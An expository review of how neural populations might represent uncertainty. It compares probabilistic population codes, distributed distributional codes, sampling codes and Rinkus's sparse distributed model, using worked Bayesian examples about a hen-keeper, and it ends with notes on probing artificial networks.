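# Sparse distributed codes, probabilistic population codes and reading uncertainty from neural activations

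## What would it mean for a neural code to represent a posterior?

A neural code is a regular relation between states of the world and patterns of activity in a group of neurons. Researchers who study perception ask whether those patterns carry an animal's uncertainty as well as its estimate, because animals behave as if they track both. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) describes a common experiment in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and reports their average direction. A correct answer earns a large reward and a wrong one earns nothing, but the subject can opt out for a guaranteed medium reward. Humans and other animals opt out when they are unsure, for example after a very brief display, which suggests that something in their brains varies with the quality of the evidence.

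A posterior distribution gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observer has taken the evidence into account. Theorists disagree about how neurons might represent one. Most established proposals, including the probabilistic population code, spread the distribution over the graded activity of a whole population. Rinkus (2017), in *A Radically New Theory of how the Brain Represents and Computes with Probabilities*, argues that a small set of cells, each either on or off, can simultaneously represent the best-matching stored item and a coarse ranking of all the others.

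### Priors, likelihoods and posteriors

Suppose that someone who keeps hens sees an animal cross the garden at dusk. It could be a cat, a hare or a fox. On past evenings 60% of the visitors were cats, 30% were hares and 10% were foxes, and these figures are the prior: the probabilities of the hypotheses before the new evidence. The animal's coat looks reddish. In that light a cat looks reddish 30% of the time, a hare 10% and a fox 90%. These are the likelihoods: how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

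$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(e \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(e \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Fox | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Hare | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The reddish coat triples the probability of a fox, but a cat is still more probable because cats are so common. The likelihoods add up to 1.3, which is allowed because each is conditioned on a different hypothesis. Ranking the animals by likelihood gives fox, cat, hare, while ranking them by posterior gives cat, fox, hare. A likelihood ranking lists the hypotheses from highest to lowest likelihood, without the exact values. It is guaranteed to match the posterior's order only when the priors are equal.

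Theories of sensory cortex disagree about whether early sensory activity already reflects the prior. Kuo and Walker (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes*, contrast likelihood codes, in which this activity depends only on the evidence and later areas apply the prior, with posterior codes, in which the prior has already shaped the activity. If foxes became common in winter, a reddish coat would evoke the same response as before in a population with a likelihood code, but a different response in one with a posterior code. Kuo and Walker knew of no experiment that had directly tried to distinguish the two.

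Unlike the colour of the animal's coat, uncertainty is a property of the observer, as Walker, Pohl and colleagues stress in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2023). It depends on what the observer assumes about the world. A neighbour convinced that foxes never enter gardens would reach a different posterior from the same glimpse. The posterior used in an experiment is usually that of an idealised observer who knows the true statistics of the task, so the brain may use a different one.

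### Localist, dense and sparse codes

The activity vector of a population lists the activity of every unit at one moment, so a population of 20 units has a vector of 20 numbers. The units may be neurons or their counterparts in an artificial network. The numbers can be graded, like firing rates, or binary, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one. The same 20 binary units can represent the three animals in different ways.

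| Code | Active units for cat | Active units for fox | Active units for hare | Possible patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Sparse distributed | 2, 5, 11, 17 | 2, 5, 11, 19 | 2, 8, 14, 20 | 4,845 |
| Dense | 1, 2, 4, 7, 9, 10, 13, 15, 16, 20 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13, 14, 18, 20 | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15, 18, 20 | 1,048,576 |

In a localist code each item has its own unit. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, compares this to a computer keyboard, where each letter has its own key. A downstream cell can easily read such a code, and any number of items can be active at once without confusion. But 20 units can represent at most 20 items, and the code does not generalise, so nothing the hen-keeper's brain learned about cats would apply to foxes. Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, allow a localist code to have several units per item,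 as long as no unit represents two items.

A dense code uses about half of the units for every item, as the binary ASCII code does for characters. The toy population can then represent 2^20 different items. But each pair of animals in the dense row of the table shares five of its ten active units, the number expected by chance for unrelated patterns, and a reader must look at the whole population to learn anything. Two superimposed dense patterns are also hard to separate. When the units are graded, each unit's exact level matters. Rinkus calls such a representation fully distributed and puts most probabilistic population codes in this class.

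A sparse distributed code represents each item by a small set of active units out of many, and the sets for different items may overlap. Its capacity lies between the extremes and grows fast with size. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, count 91,390 codes with 4 active units out of 40, and about 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ with 40 out of 2,048. They define overlap as the number of active units that two codes share, which for binary vectors is their dot product. In the toy code, cat and fox share three of their four active units (75%), while cat and hare share one (25%). Unrelated codes with 4 active units out of 20 share only 0.8 units on average, so an overlap of three can carry information about similarity, provided that whatever assigns the codes gives similar inputs similar sets. Rinkus's ranking depends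 on overlaps of this kind.

A sparse code can represent only a few items at once. Suppose units 8, 14, 19 and 20 code for a fourth animal, a badger. When the cat and badger codes are both active, all four units of the fox code and all four of the hare code are on, although neither animal is there. Földiák calls these false items "ghost" items.

A sparse code needs some mechanism to keep the number of active units low. In cortex, inhibitory neurons provide much of this control. Modellers often replace them with a rule called k-winners-take-all, which keeps the k most strongly driven units active and silences the rest. In an example from *Formation of cell assemblies with iterative winners-take-all computation and excitation-inhibition balance* (Osaulenko and Ulianych, 2021), k is 2, and inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four units produce the output 0, 0, 1, 1. The rule is equivalent to applying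 the same threshold to every unit and adjusting it until exactly k units exceed it. Osaulenko and Ulianych note that it turns similar inputs into similar codes even when the connections are random.

They also count the fixed k as a defect, because the number of active cells in real tissue varies from moment to moment and a stimulus can come to activate fewer cells as it becomes familiar. Under strict k-winners-take-all, total activity is the same whether the evidence is clear or very poor, so it cannot express confidence. If the units are also binary, any information beyond the best guess must be encoded in which units are active.

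### Four grades of content

Neural activity could represent some or all of a posterior. At minimum, it could represent only the most probable hypothesis ("cat"). It could add a single confidence value, which might be the probability of that hypothesis, the standard deviation of the posterior, or its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. Walker and colleagues warn that these summaries lose different information. For example, if only two orientations of a bar are probable, and equally so, the entropy is the same whether they are close together or far apart, but the standard deviation is larger when they are far apart. More completely, activity could rank all the hypotheses by likelihood, or give the probability of each in a normalised posterior, where the probabilities add up to one.

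These grades are only partly ordered by how much information they provide. The other three can be derived from a normalised posterior, although a ranking by likelihood alone also requires the priors. But a ranking doesn't include a confidence value, and a confidence value doesn't determine the order of the runners-up.

The information an observer loses at each grade affects its decisions. Suppose shutting the hen-house causes the keeper 1 unit of trouble, and leaving it open causes 5 if the animal is a fox and none otherwise. Shutting the door then causes less expected trouble whenever the probability of a fox exceeds 0.2.

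| Posterior | Cat | Fox | Hare | Expected cost of leaving the door open | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.5 | Shut |
| B | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.3 | Leave open |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Leave open |

A and C have the same best guess, the same probability for it, and the same entropy (about 1.3 bits), but they require opposite actions because the probabilities of the fox and the hare are swapped in C. Ranking the animals by probability would distinguish A from C, but not A from B, which have the same ranking and also require opposite actions.

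A ranking is also not enough when new evidence arrives. Suppose a noise from the bushes is three times as probable if the animal is a fox as if it is a cat or a hare. An observer who starts from A should now consider the fox most probable, at about 0.56, while one who starts from B should still favor the cat, at about 0.80. An observer who had kept only the order "cat, fox, hare" could not tell which conclusion to draw. Combining evidence over time, which is much of what posteriors are used for, requires the ratios between the probabilities.

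Some tasks don't require the full posterior. If the keeper only has to name the animal, and every correct answer earns the same reward, the best guess does just as well. In an opt-out task with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 7 for abstaining, the keeper also needs the probability that the best guess is right. The keeper should abstain under A, where answering earns 6 on average, and answer under B, where it earns 9. A ranking is enough to decide which possibility to check first. Good performance on a task therefore shows only that a brain or network represents as much about the posterior as the task requires. Walker and colleagues regard it as an open empirical question whether observers use full distributions or summaries.

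### Decodable, formatted, used

"This population represents the posterior" can mean three things. The weakest is that the posterior is decodable, meaning that someone with access to the activity could compute it, and this is true of almost any activity. Lippl and colleagues consider a single neuron whose firing rate rises with the speed of an approaching car. An ideal observer who knew the neuron's noise and the usual speeds on that road could use the firing rate to compute a posterior over speeds. On this reading every representation is probabilistic, a result they call pan-probabilism. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the same problem in artificial networks the "readout fallacy". A powerful enough decoder can compute the posterior from a layer that merely copies its input, even though the layer has done no inference.

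A stronger claim is that the activity has the format of a posterior, meaning that a simple reader can extract the probabilities from it. Researchers usually take the simple reader to be a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the activities, roughly as a single downstream neuron might. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, illustrate the difference with the retina. Its output contains the information about which object is in view, but only a complicated nonlinear computation can extract it, whereas a linear decoder can read some properties of objects from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Format always depends on the assumed reader. A person's own brain can get from retina to object, and Baker and colleagues compare the case to an encrypted file, which anyone with the key can read.

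The strongest claim is that later stages use the activity as a posterior. This is a causal claim, so correlation cannot settle it. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine a person deciding whether to eat an apple, with a brain area that represents ripeness and drives the choice. Activity spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision, yet recordings from that area would still predict both the ripeness and the choice. Direct intervention is a better test. When experimenters stimulated middle temporal neurons that prefer a certain direction of motion, a monkey's reports shifted towards that direction. The equivalent test for a posterior would be to alter the represented probability of a fox, leave the glimpse unchanged, and see whether this affects the decision to shut the door.

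### The same terms in artificial networks

An artificial neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple units. A hidden activation is the output of a unit between the input and the final output. The hidden activations of one layer form an activity vector, just as firing rates do. Unlike a neurophysiologist, someone studying an artificial network can record all of these activations and change any of them.

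A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from hidden activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the method to studies of linguistic structure, such as parts of speech and syntax, and calls it one of the most widely used tools for examining networks. A successful probe shows that a property can be decoded from the activations and, if the probe is linear, something about the property's format. But "Decodability is not causality", as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, puts it, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property.

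Most large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text, are transformers. At each token, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes this vector as a running sum to which every block of the network adds. The residual stream has become the standard place to attach a probe.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will have its own meaning. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists several versions that differ in the function that selects the active entries. One version, TopK, keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, which is the same as k-winners-take-all except that the winners keep graded values.

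Rinkus's model of cortex and a TopK dictionary have a similar form. In both, competition selects a few active units out of many, and the active sets for different inputs can overlap. It is an open question whether such a set in the cortical model can represent a likelihood ranking, or even a normalised posterior, rather than only a best guess. The answer may not carry over to artificial networks, since nobody trained a language model to store hypotheses as overlapping sets of units.

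## How do the established theories say cortex represents uncertainty?

Neurophysiologists often describe a sensory neuron by its tuning curve, its average firing rate for each value of some variable. A neuron in the middle temporal area, for instance, fires fastest for one direction of motion and more slowly as the motion departs from it. Most early work on populations of such neurons was about how to extract one value from many noisy responses. In *Probabilistic Interpretation of Population Codes*, Zemel, Dayan and Pouget (1998) asked how a population could encode a whole distribution. They considered a rat that is unsure which of two places it is in, in which case the cells that prefer each place might both be active. They also considered a monkey watching dots that move in many directions at once, so that no single direction describes the display.

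The standard method assumed that a single true value caused the spikes and used Bayes' rule to infer a distribution over that value. Zemel and colleagues showed that if the tuning curves are Gaussian (bell-shaped), this distribution always has a single peak and is never wider than the tuning curves. In one simulation, they set the activities of 50 neurons to reflect a target that was equally likely to be near −2 or near 2. The standard method put all the probability into a very narrow peak halfway between, where the target was unlikely to be.

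### Probabilistic population codes

Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget (2006) kept ordinary tuning curves and argued that noise already makes neural responses a code for uncertainty. Echeveste and Lengyel (2018) explain in *The Redemption of Noise* that the same stimulus evokes a different pattern of spikes each time, so any one pattern could have come from several stimuli. If the likelihood is high for only a narrow range of stimuli, there is little uncertainty about which one was present.

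Suppose neuron *i* has the tuning curve $f_i(s)$, where *s* is the stimulus, and fires $r_i$ spikes in a short window. In the simplest version the neurons are independent and their noise is Poisson, which implies that the variance of each spike count equals its mean. The probability of the whole pattern **r** is then a product over neurons:

$$p(\mathbf{r} \mid s) = \prod_i \frac{e^{-f_i(s)}\, f_i(s)^{r_i}}{r_i!}$$

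Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\mathbf{r} \mid s) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(s) \;-\; \sum_i f_i(s) \;-\; \sum_i \log r_i!$$

The last term does not depend on *s*. Neither does the middle one if the tuning curves cover the range of stimuli evenly, because the expected total activity is then the same for every stimulus. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule leaves

$$\log p(s \mid \mathbf{r}) = \mathbf{h}(s) \cdot \mathbf{r} + \text{constant}, \qquad h_i(s) = \log f_i(s)$$

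The constant only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each spike from neuron *i* adds a fixed profile, $h_i(s)$, to the log posterior, so a downstream reader can compare any two stimuli by taking a weighted sum of the spike counts. This linear readout of log probability defines the best-known PPC.

If the tuning curves are Gaussian, with width σ, preferred stimuli $s_i$ and a common height *g*, the posterior is Gaussian too:

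$$\text{mean} = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i r_i}$$

The height *g* is the population's gain. Raising the contrast of an image raises the gain, so the neurons fire more spikes and the posterior narrows. Doubling the number of spikes halves the posterior's variance. A decoder can compute the posterior without the gain, because log *g* adds the same amount to the log probability of every stimulus.

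### Combining two cues by addition

Suppose the hen-keeper hears a rustle and glimpses a shape, and takes both to come from the same animal. The rustle puts the animal at 10 degrees to the right of the gate, with a variance of 4. The glimpse puts it at 20 degrees, with a variance of 1. If the cues are independent and the prior is flat, Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods. For Gaussians this means adding the inverse variances and weighting each mean by its inverse variance:

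$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{1}} = 0.8, \qquad \text{mean} = 0.8 \times \left(\frac{10}{4} + \frac{20}{1}\right) = 18$$

A network with a PPC can get this answer by adding spike counts. In the table below, one population responds to the rustle and another to the glimpse. Both have Gaussian tuning curves with a width of 10 degrees, and each column gives the spike counts for neurons that prefer a given direction.

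| | −10° | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° | 50° | Total | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rustle | 1 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| Glimpse | 1 | 5 | 24 | 40 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 11 | 35 | 46 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 125 | 18 | 0.8 |

The third population receives 125 spikes, which the formulas above convert to a mean of 18 and a variance of 100/125, or 0.8. The glimpse affects the mean more because it evoked four times as many spikes, and no part of the network computes a variance or a weight.

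Addition works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the two populations had different tuning curves, the network would need to apply suitable connection weights before adding their activity. The network can combine evidence that arrives over time in the same way, by keeping a running total of spikes. Echeveste and Lengyel compare this to the drift-diffusion model of decision-making, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold.

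If both populations already include the same non-flat prior, adding their activity counts that prior twice. This is one reason to have early populations encode likelihoods and to add the prior once, later. Kuo and Walker use the classic PPC as their main example of a likelihood code. But a PPC can also encode a posterior, because the log prior is just another term in the sum.

### What a PPC assumes, and what it makes hard

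Real neurons are neither independent nor exactly Poisson, but Ma and colleagues showed that a looser condition, which they called Poisson-like variability, is enough. When a nuisance variable such as contrast changes the responses, their means, variances and covariances must scale by the same factor, so that the ratio of variance to mean (the Fano factor) stays constant. Otherwise the same count of 25 spikes would be more reliable at one contrast than at another, and the reader could not take it to mean a variance of 4. They also assumed translation-invariant tuning, meaning that when the stimulus changes, the pattern of activity shifts along the population but keeps its shape.

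Echeveste and Lengyel doubt that cortex meets these conditions exactly. Fano factors change when a stimulus appears and when its contrast changes, and translation invariance is, in their view, a rather crude approximation. The theory also requires output neurons to add their inputs without noise, which fits poorly with the variability of cortical circuits. They worry most about the number of nuisance variables. Experiments had varied at most one, usually contrast, whereas a natural scene also varies in phase, aperture and the identity of the objects. Theoretical work suggests that varying several nuisance variables together can easily destroy linear decodability, in which case the population no longer has a linear PPC.

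Even when the assumptions hold, some calculations are awkward for a PPC. Suppose the keeper wants the probability that the animal is *not* a fox. Under the posterior from the first glimpse (cat 0.6, fox 0.3, hare 0.1), that probability is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Adding the probabilities of alternatives like this is the core of marginalisation, which removes a variable the observer does not care about. But a PPC represents the logarithms of probabilities, here −0.51 for the cat and −2.30 for the hare, and no fixed weighted sum of these gives the logarithm of the total. The network has to undo the logarithms, add, and take the logarithm again, or approximate this.

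*How Does the Brain Compute with Probabilities?* (Haefner, Savin and colleagues, 2024), a review written jointly by proponents of rival codes, describes one known solution for Gaussian posteriors. Neurons multiply pairs of inputs, then divide by a weighted total of the population's activity (divisive normalisation). Both steps are biologically plausible, but they make the code less simple than the cue-combination example suggests. *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback* notes that theorists have repeatedly invoked these operations for more complex tasks.

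Representing many variables at once is also difficult. An unrestricted joint distribution over 20 variables with ten values each has 10²⁰ − 1 free probabilities, far more than any population could hold as separate parameters. A Gaussian over 20 variables needs only 230 parameters (20 means, 20 variances and 190 covariances), but it has one peak and can express only linear dependencies. Treating the variables as independent needs even fewer parameters but discards all dependencies. Haefner and colleagues reject the criticism that PPCs suit only simple laboratory tasks, because later models represent several interacting variables. Those models still restrict the joint distribution to a manageable family.

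The shape of the tuning curves limits the number of peaks in the posterior. The simplest PPC uses the formula that Zemel and colleagues had found inadequate, so it too can produce only one peak, no wider than a tuning curve. In their simulations, giving the neurons some baseline activity allowed two peaks, but each was much too narrow. Other kernels can represent broader or more complicated posteriors, provided the circuit that produces the spikes sets them accordingly.

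### Distributed distributional codes

Zemel and colleagues proposed that the distribution itself should determine the firing rates. Each neuron keeps its tuning curve, but under uncertainty its mean rate is the average of that curve over all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. They called this the extended Poisson model, and later theorists developed it into the distributed distributional code. In the notation of Haefner and colleagues, where *z* is the hidden variable, *o* the observation and $\phi_i$ the neuron's encoding function, the rate is

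$$r_i = \int \phi_i(z)\, p(z \mid o)\, dz$$

The extended model reduces to an ordinary tuning curve when the observer is certain. If a rat is unsure which of two places it is in, cells for both places are active. In simulations by Zemel and colleagues, the model recovered broad, narrow and two-peaked distributions from the activities of the same 50 neurons.

For the keeper's three animals the integral becomes a sum. Imagine three neurons whose rates under certainty, in spikes per second, are as follows.

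| Neuron | Certain of cat | Certain of fox | Certain of hare | Rate at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 7 |

A DDC makes expected values easy to compute. For these neurons, the expected loss from leaving the hen-house open (5 if the animal is a fox) is (4 × 19 − 27 − 7)/28 = 1.5, where 19 is the rate of neuron 2 and 27 and 7 are the rates of the other two. A downstream neuron could compute this weighted sum without reconstructing the probabilities. If the fox and the hare swapped probabilities, the rates would become 25, 13 and 13, and the same weights would give 0.5.

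With three suitable neurons and three hypotheses, the rates determine the posterior completely, but for a continuous variable they usually don't, because many distributions may share the same finite set of averages. Noisy rates may also match no distribution at all. Zemel and colleagues therefore described the ideal decoder as one that returns a probability distribution over distributions, and then approximated its most likely member. A decoder could instead choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit, to assume as little as possible beyond the averages. The theory's proponents argue that the brain seldom needs to decode a full distribution, because decisions and learning depend on expected values.

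PPCs and DDCs are closely related. With maximum-entropy decoding, both represent distributions from an exponential family, but a PPC is linear in the natural parameters and a DDC is linear in the expectation parameters. For a Gaussian, the natural parameters are essentially the mean divided by the variance, and one over the variance. The expectation parameters are the mean and the mean of the square. This difference matters in the example of the keeper's two cues.

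| | Natural parameters | Expectation parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rustle (mean 10, variance 4) | 2.5 and 0.25 | 10 and 104 |
| Glimpse (mean 20, variance 1) | 20 and 1 | 20 and 401 |
| Both cues combined (mean 18, variance 0.8) | 22.5 and 1.25 | 18 and 324.8 |

When cues are combined, their natural parameters add. A distributed distributional code (DDC) represents expectation parameters, which do not add, so it must multiply activities and then normalise the result. Haefner and colleagues describe this normalisation as hard to calculate.

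Marginalisation, by contrast, is easier with a DDC than with a linear PPC. The rustle and the glimpse are so far apart that the keeper might suspect one of them was misleading, without knowing which. If the keeper gives each an even chance of being right, the posterior has two peaks, and its expectation parameters are the averages of the two rows, 15 and 252.5. A DDC can compute these averages linearly, but a linear PPC cannot.

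Many useful calculations need both marginalisation and multiplication. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a moving object, marginalises to predict the next position, then multiplies that prediction by the likelihood of the new measurement. Haefner and colleagues suggest that the brain might use PPCs and DDCs at different stages or in different groups of neurons. Converting between them is possible in principle, since each set of parameters determines the other, but for large models it can require too much computation to be practical.

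### Sampling codes

In the two codes described so far, moment-to-moment variability in neural responses is noise around the represented distribution. In *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2002) proposed that the variability itself represents the distribution, with a population's responses at any moment being a random draw from the posterior over the variables in the brain's model of the world. Fiser, Berkes, Orbán and Lengyel (2010) developed the idea into a general account of perception and learning.

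In most versions each neuron represents one variable, and its current activity is a possible value of that variable. The activity might be a membrane potential, a firing rate, or the presence or absence of a spike. After *n* samples, the posterior is approximately the collection of values visited so far. A neural circuit can generate the samples if its dynamics follow a rule such as Langevin sampling, which updates the current values **z** in small steps:

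$$\mathbf{z}_{t+1} = \mathbf{z}_t + \alpha \nabla \log p(\mathbf{z}_t \mid o) + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t$$

The gradient term moves the activity towards more probable values, and the random term $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t$ perturbs it. With the right amount of noise, the circuit spends time in each state roughly in proportion to that state's posterior probability. An alternative, Gibbs sampling, redraws one variable at a time, given the current values of the others, and needs only local connections. *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* shows that Poisson spiking could supply the randomness, with the recurrent connections storing the prior and the feedforward input conveying the likelihood. Other sampling models rely on competition between neurons, as in winner-take-all circuits.

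Sampling makes marginalisation trivial, because a reader interested in one variable can ignore the neurons for the rest. It can also represent posteriors with several peaks and complicated dependencies, because variables that depend on each other in the posterior vary together in the samples. The drawback is that estimating a probability takes many samples, and therefore time. A single sample of "fox" looks the same whether the probability of a fox is 0.3 or 0.9. If the true probability is 0.3, an estimate from ten independent samples has a standard error of about 0.14, and one from a hundred samples about 0.05. The hare has a probability of 0.1, but ten samples would miss it about 35% of the time.

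According to *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, a new independent sample arrives every few tens of milliseconds if membrane potentials represent the samples, and every few hundred milliseconds if spike counts do. At one every 30 milliseconds, a hundred samples take three seconds, and the scene has probably changed by then. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* similarly argues that the basic sampling code is unsuitable when the posterior changes quickly. Defenders reply that people may need only a few samples for many tasks, and that several neurons coding for the same variable could provide several samples at once. The second solution is faster but uses more neurons, so it gives up part of the code's advantage of needing few.

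### The three codes compared

The codes differ in how long a reader must observe them. A PPC or DDC represents the whole distribution in each time window, but shortening the window affects the two codes differently. In the simplest PPC, halving the window roughly halves the number of spikes and doubles the variance of the decoded posterior. In a DDC, a shorter window makes the estimated rates noisier but doesn't systematically widen the distribution they encode.

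| | PPC | DDC | Sampling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity represents | Log probability, through a linear readout | Expected values under the posterior | One possible value of each variable |
| Content of a single moment | A whole distribution | A set of averages that constrains the distribution | One sample, with no measure of uncertainty |
| Time for a readout | One short counting window | One short counting window, longer if noise is high | Many windows, more for rare hypotheses |
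| Neurons as variables are added | Exponential growth for an arbitrary joint distribution, less for restricted families | The same | Linear growth in the basic version |
| Simple operation | Combining independent evidence | Marginalisation and expected values | Marginalisation and expected values |
| Typical effect of greater uncertainty | Lower total activity | Activity spread over more neurons | More variability |

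The effects in the last row refer to uncertainty about the variable that the neurons represent, which may not be the variable an experimenter has chosen, so telling the codes apart by these effects is harder than it might seem.

### When a sampling code is also a PPC

*A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues, 2018) proves that one population can have both a sampling code and a probabilistic population code. The paper models neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. In this model, the brain treats an image as a weighted sum of small features, such as short edges, plus noise, and each neuron's activity is a sample from the posterior over the weight of its feature. The brain's model has no variable for orientation, but the experimenter shows gratings that differ only in orientation, *s*, and wants to know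 what the activity implies about *s*.

Shivkumar and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to a long run of samples. As the number of samples grows, every detail of the run drops out except the average activity of each neuron, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, which is its firing rate. For gratings shown equally often at each orientation, the result is

$$\log p(s \mid \bar{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{h}(s) \cdot \bar{\mathbf{x}} + \text{constant}, \qquad h_i(s) = \frac{\mathbf{T}(s) \cdot \mathbf{a}_i}{\sigma^2}$$

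where $\mathbf{T}(s)$ is the image of the grating, $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the feature of neuron *i*, and σ² is now the variance of the noise between the intended image and the brain's input. This is the equation of a linear PPC. A neuron contributes more log probability to the orientations whose gratings resemble its feature. If the features are binary, either present or absent, each firing rate is also proportional to the probability that its feature is present. The same rates then represent probabilities of features and log probabilities of orientations.

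The variability of the samples represents uncertainty about the features, but uncertainty about orientation depends only on the samples' average. Adding noise to a grating makes its orientation less certain, but does not necessarily make the neurons more variable.

The equivalence is exact only for infinitely many samples. With a few samples, the decoded posterior is broad and changes from run to run. The kernels $\mathbf{h}(s)$ depend on the images, so a later brain area would need different weights for gratings and for rotated pictures of houses. This PPC also changes with contrast, unlike that of Ma and colleagues. Shivkumar and colleagues offered their model to show that the two interpretations are compatible, not as a good description of V1.

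Lange, Shivkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Encoding and Decoding as Distinct Perspectives on Neural Coding*, trace part of the long dispute between sampling theories and PPCs to a difference in perspective. Sampling theories mostly belong to the encoding tradition, in which theorists start with the variables of the brain's own model and work out how neurons represent the posterior over them. PPCs mostly belong to the decoding tradition, where the starting point is a variable in the world, such as orientation, and the aim is to infer it from neural activity. The question of whether a population has a PPC or a sampling code is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variable.

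Sampling and DDCs have a simpler link. The average of a function over many samples estimates its expected value, so averaging suitable sampling activity over time produces a DDC. In intermediate schemes, the activity at each moment represents the parameters of a randomly drawn distribution instead of a single value.

### What the rival camps agreed on

The review by Haefner and colleagues grew out of an adversarial collaboration in which supporters of PPCs, DDCs and sampling tried to state their theories in common terms. They agreed that neural activity represents a distribution only if later computations treat it as one, following the rules of probability, so being able to decode a posterior from the activity is not enough.

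They also agreed that a testable theory must specify which variables the probabilities concern, what model of the world the brain assumes, which features of neural activity matter, and what those features capture about the posterior. If a prediction fails, a defender can blame any of these choices instead of the code. For example, raising the contrast of a grating makes its orientation more certain, so if V1 neurons sampled orientation directly, their tuning curves should become narrower. Instead, the curves mostly grow taller and keep their width. This doesn't rule out sampling, because some sampling models predict the observed scaling if the neurons sample image features.

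Supporters of sampling see variability as part of the computation, while the other two camps regard it as noise or a by-product of imperfect inference. The three camps also haven't settled whether the brain uses one general scheme for probabilities or learns a different solution for each task, or even whether Bayesian concepts will prove useful for describing neural activity.

On the evidence up to 2024, they concluded that all three codes can explain most of the findings qualitatively, with the possible exception of spontaneous activity, the firing of sensory neurons without a stimulus. In complete darkness the likelihood is flat, so the posterior equals the prior. In a well-calibrated model, the average posterior over natural scenes also equals the prior. If activity consists of samples from the posterior, its distribution in the dark should therefore match its distribution across natural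 scenes, and some recordings support this. A DDC predicts only that the average rates match. A PPC predicts no such match, because its activity represents log probabilities and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. The argument assumes that the brain interprets darkness as missing evidence, rather than as evidence that nothing is there.

The collaborators recommended experiments that intervene on the activity, such as silencing an area that represents one variable while recording from an area that represents a related one. Under a sampling code, silence in the first area means that its variable is certainly zero, so activity in the second area should become less variable. Under a PPC, silence carries no information about the first variable, so the second area should represent its own variable with less certainty and its average activity should fall.

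## How is a single sparse code supposed to rank every stored item?

The established codes represent uncertainty by how strongly neurons fire or how their firing varies over time. Sparsey, the theory of cortex that Rinkus has developed since his 1996 doctoral thesis, represents it only by which units are active. Rinkus first presented the model as an account of memory for sequences, and later as a theory of how the brain represents probabilities.

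### The coding field and its readout

Rinkus divides a population of neurons, which he calls a coding field, into Q modules of K binary units each. One unit wins in each module (k-winners-take-all with k = 1), so every code has Q active units and there are $K^Q$ possible codes. Four modules of three units, for example, allow 81 codes.

Rinkus (2017), in *A cortical sparse distributed coding model linking mini- and macrocolumn-scale functionality* (first published in 2010), identifies the coding field with a macrocolumn, a patch of cortex 300 to 600 micrometres across, and the modules with its minicolumns. A macrocolumn has about 70 minicolumns, each containing about 20 pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, so a code would consist of about 70 active cells out of about 1,400. Rinkus calls the detailed circuit he proposes "highly speculative".

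The likelihood of a stored item, on this theory, is the fraction of its code that is currently active. If $S$ is the set of active units and $S_x$ is the code of item *x*, then

$$L(x) = \frac{|S \cap S_x|}{Q}$$

In an illustration with seven modules and five stored items, the first item's code shares four units with the second item's, three with the third's, two with the fourth's and none with the fifth's. When the first code is fully active, the other four are therefore 4/7, 3/7, 2/7 and 0 active. With the first item's 7/7, these fractions rank the five items, but they add up to 16/7, so they are not a normalised posterior. Rinkus chose these codes by hand to show what he wants a learning rule to produce.

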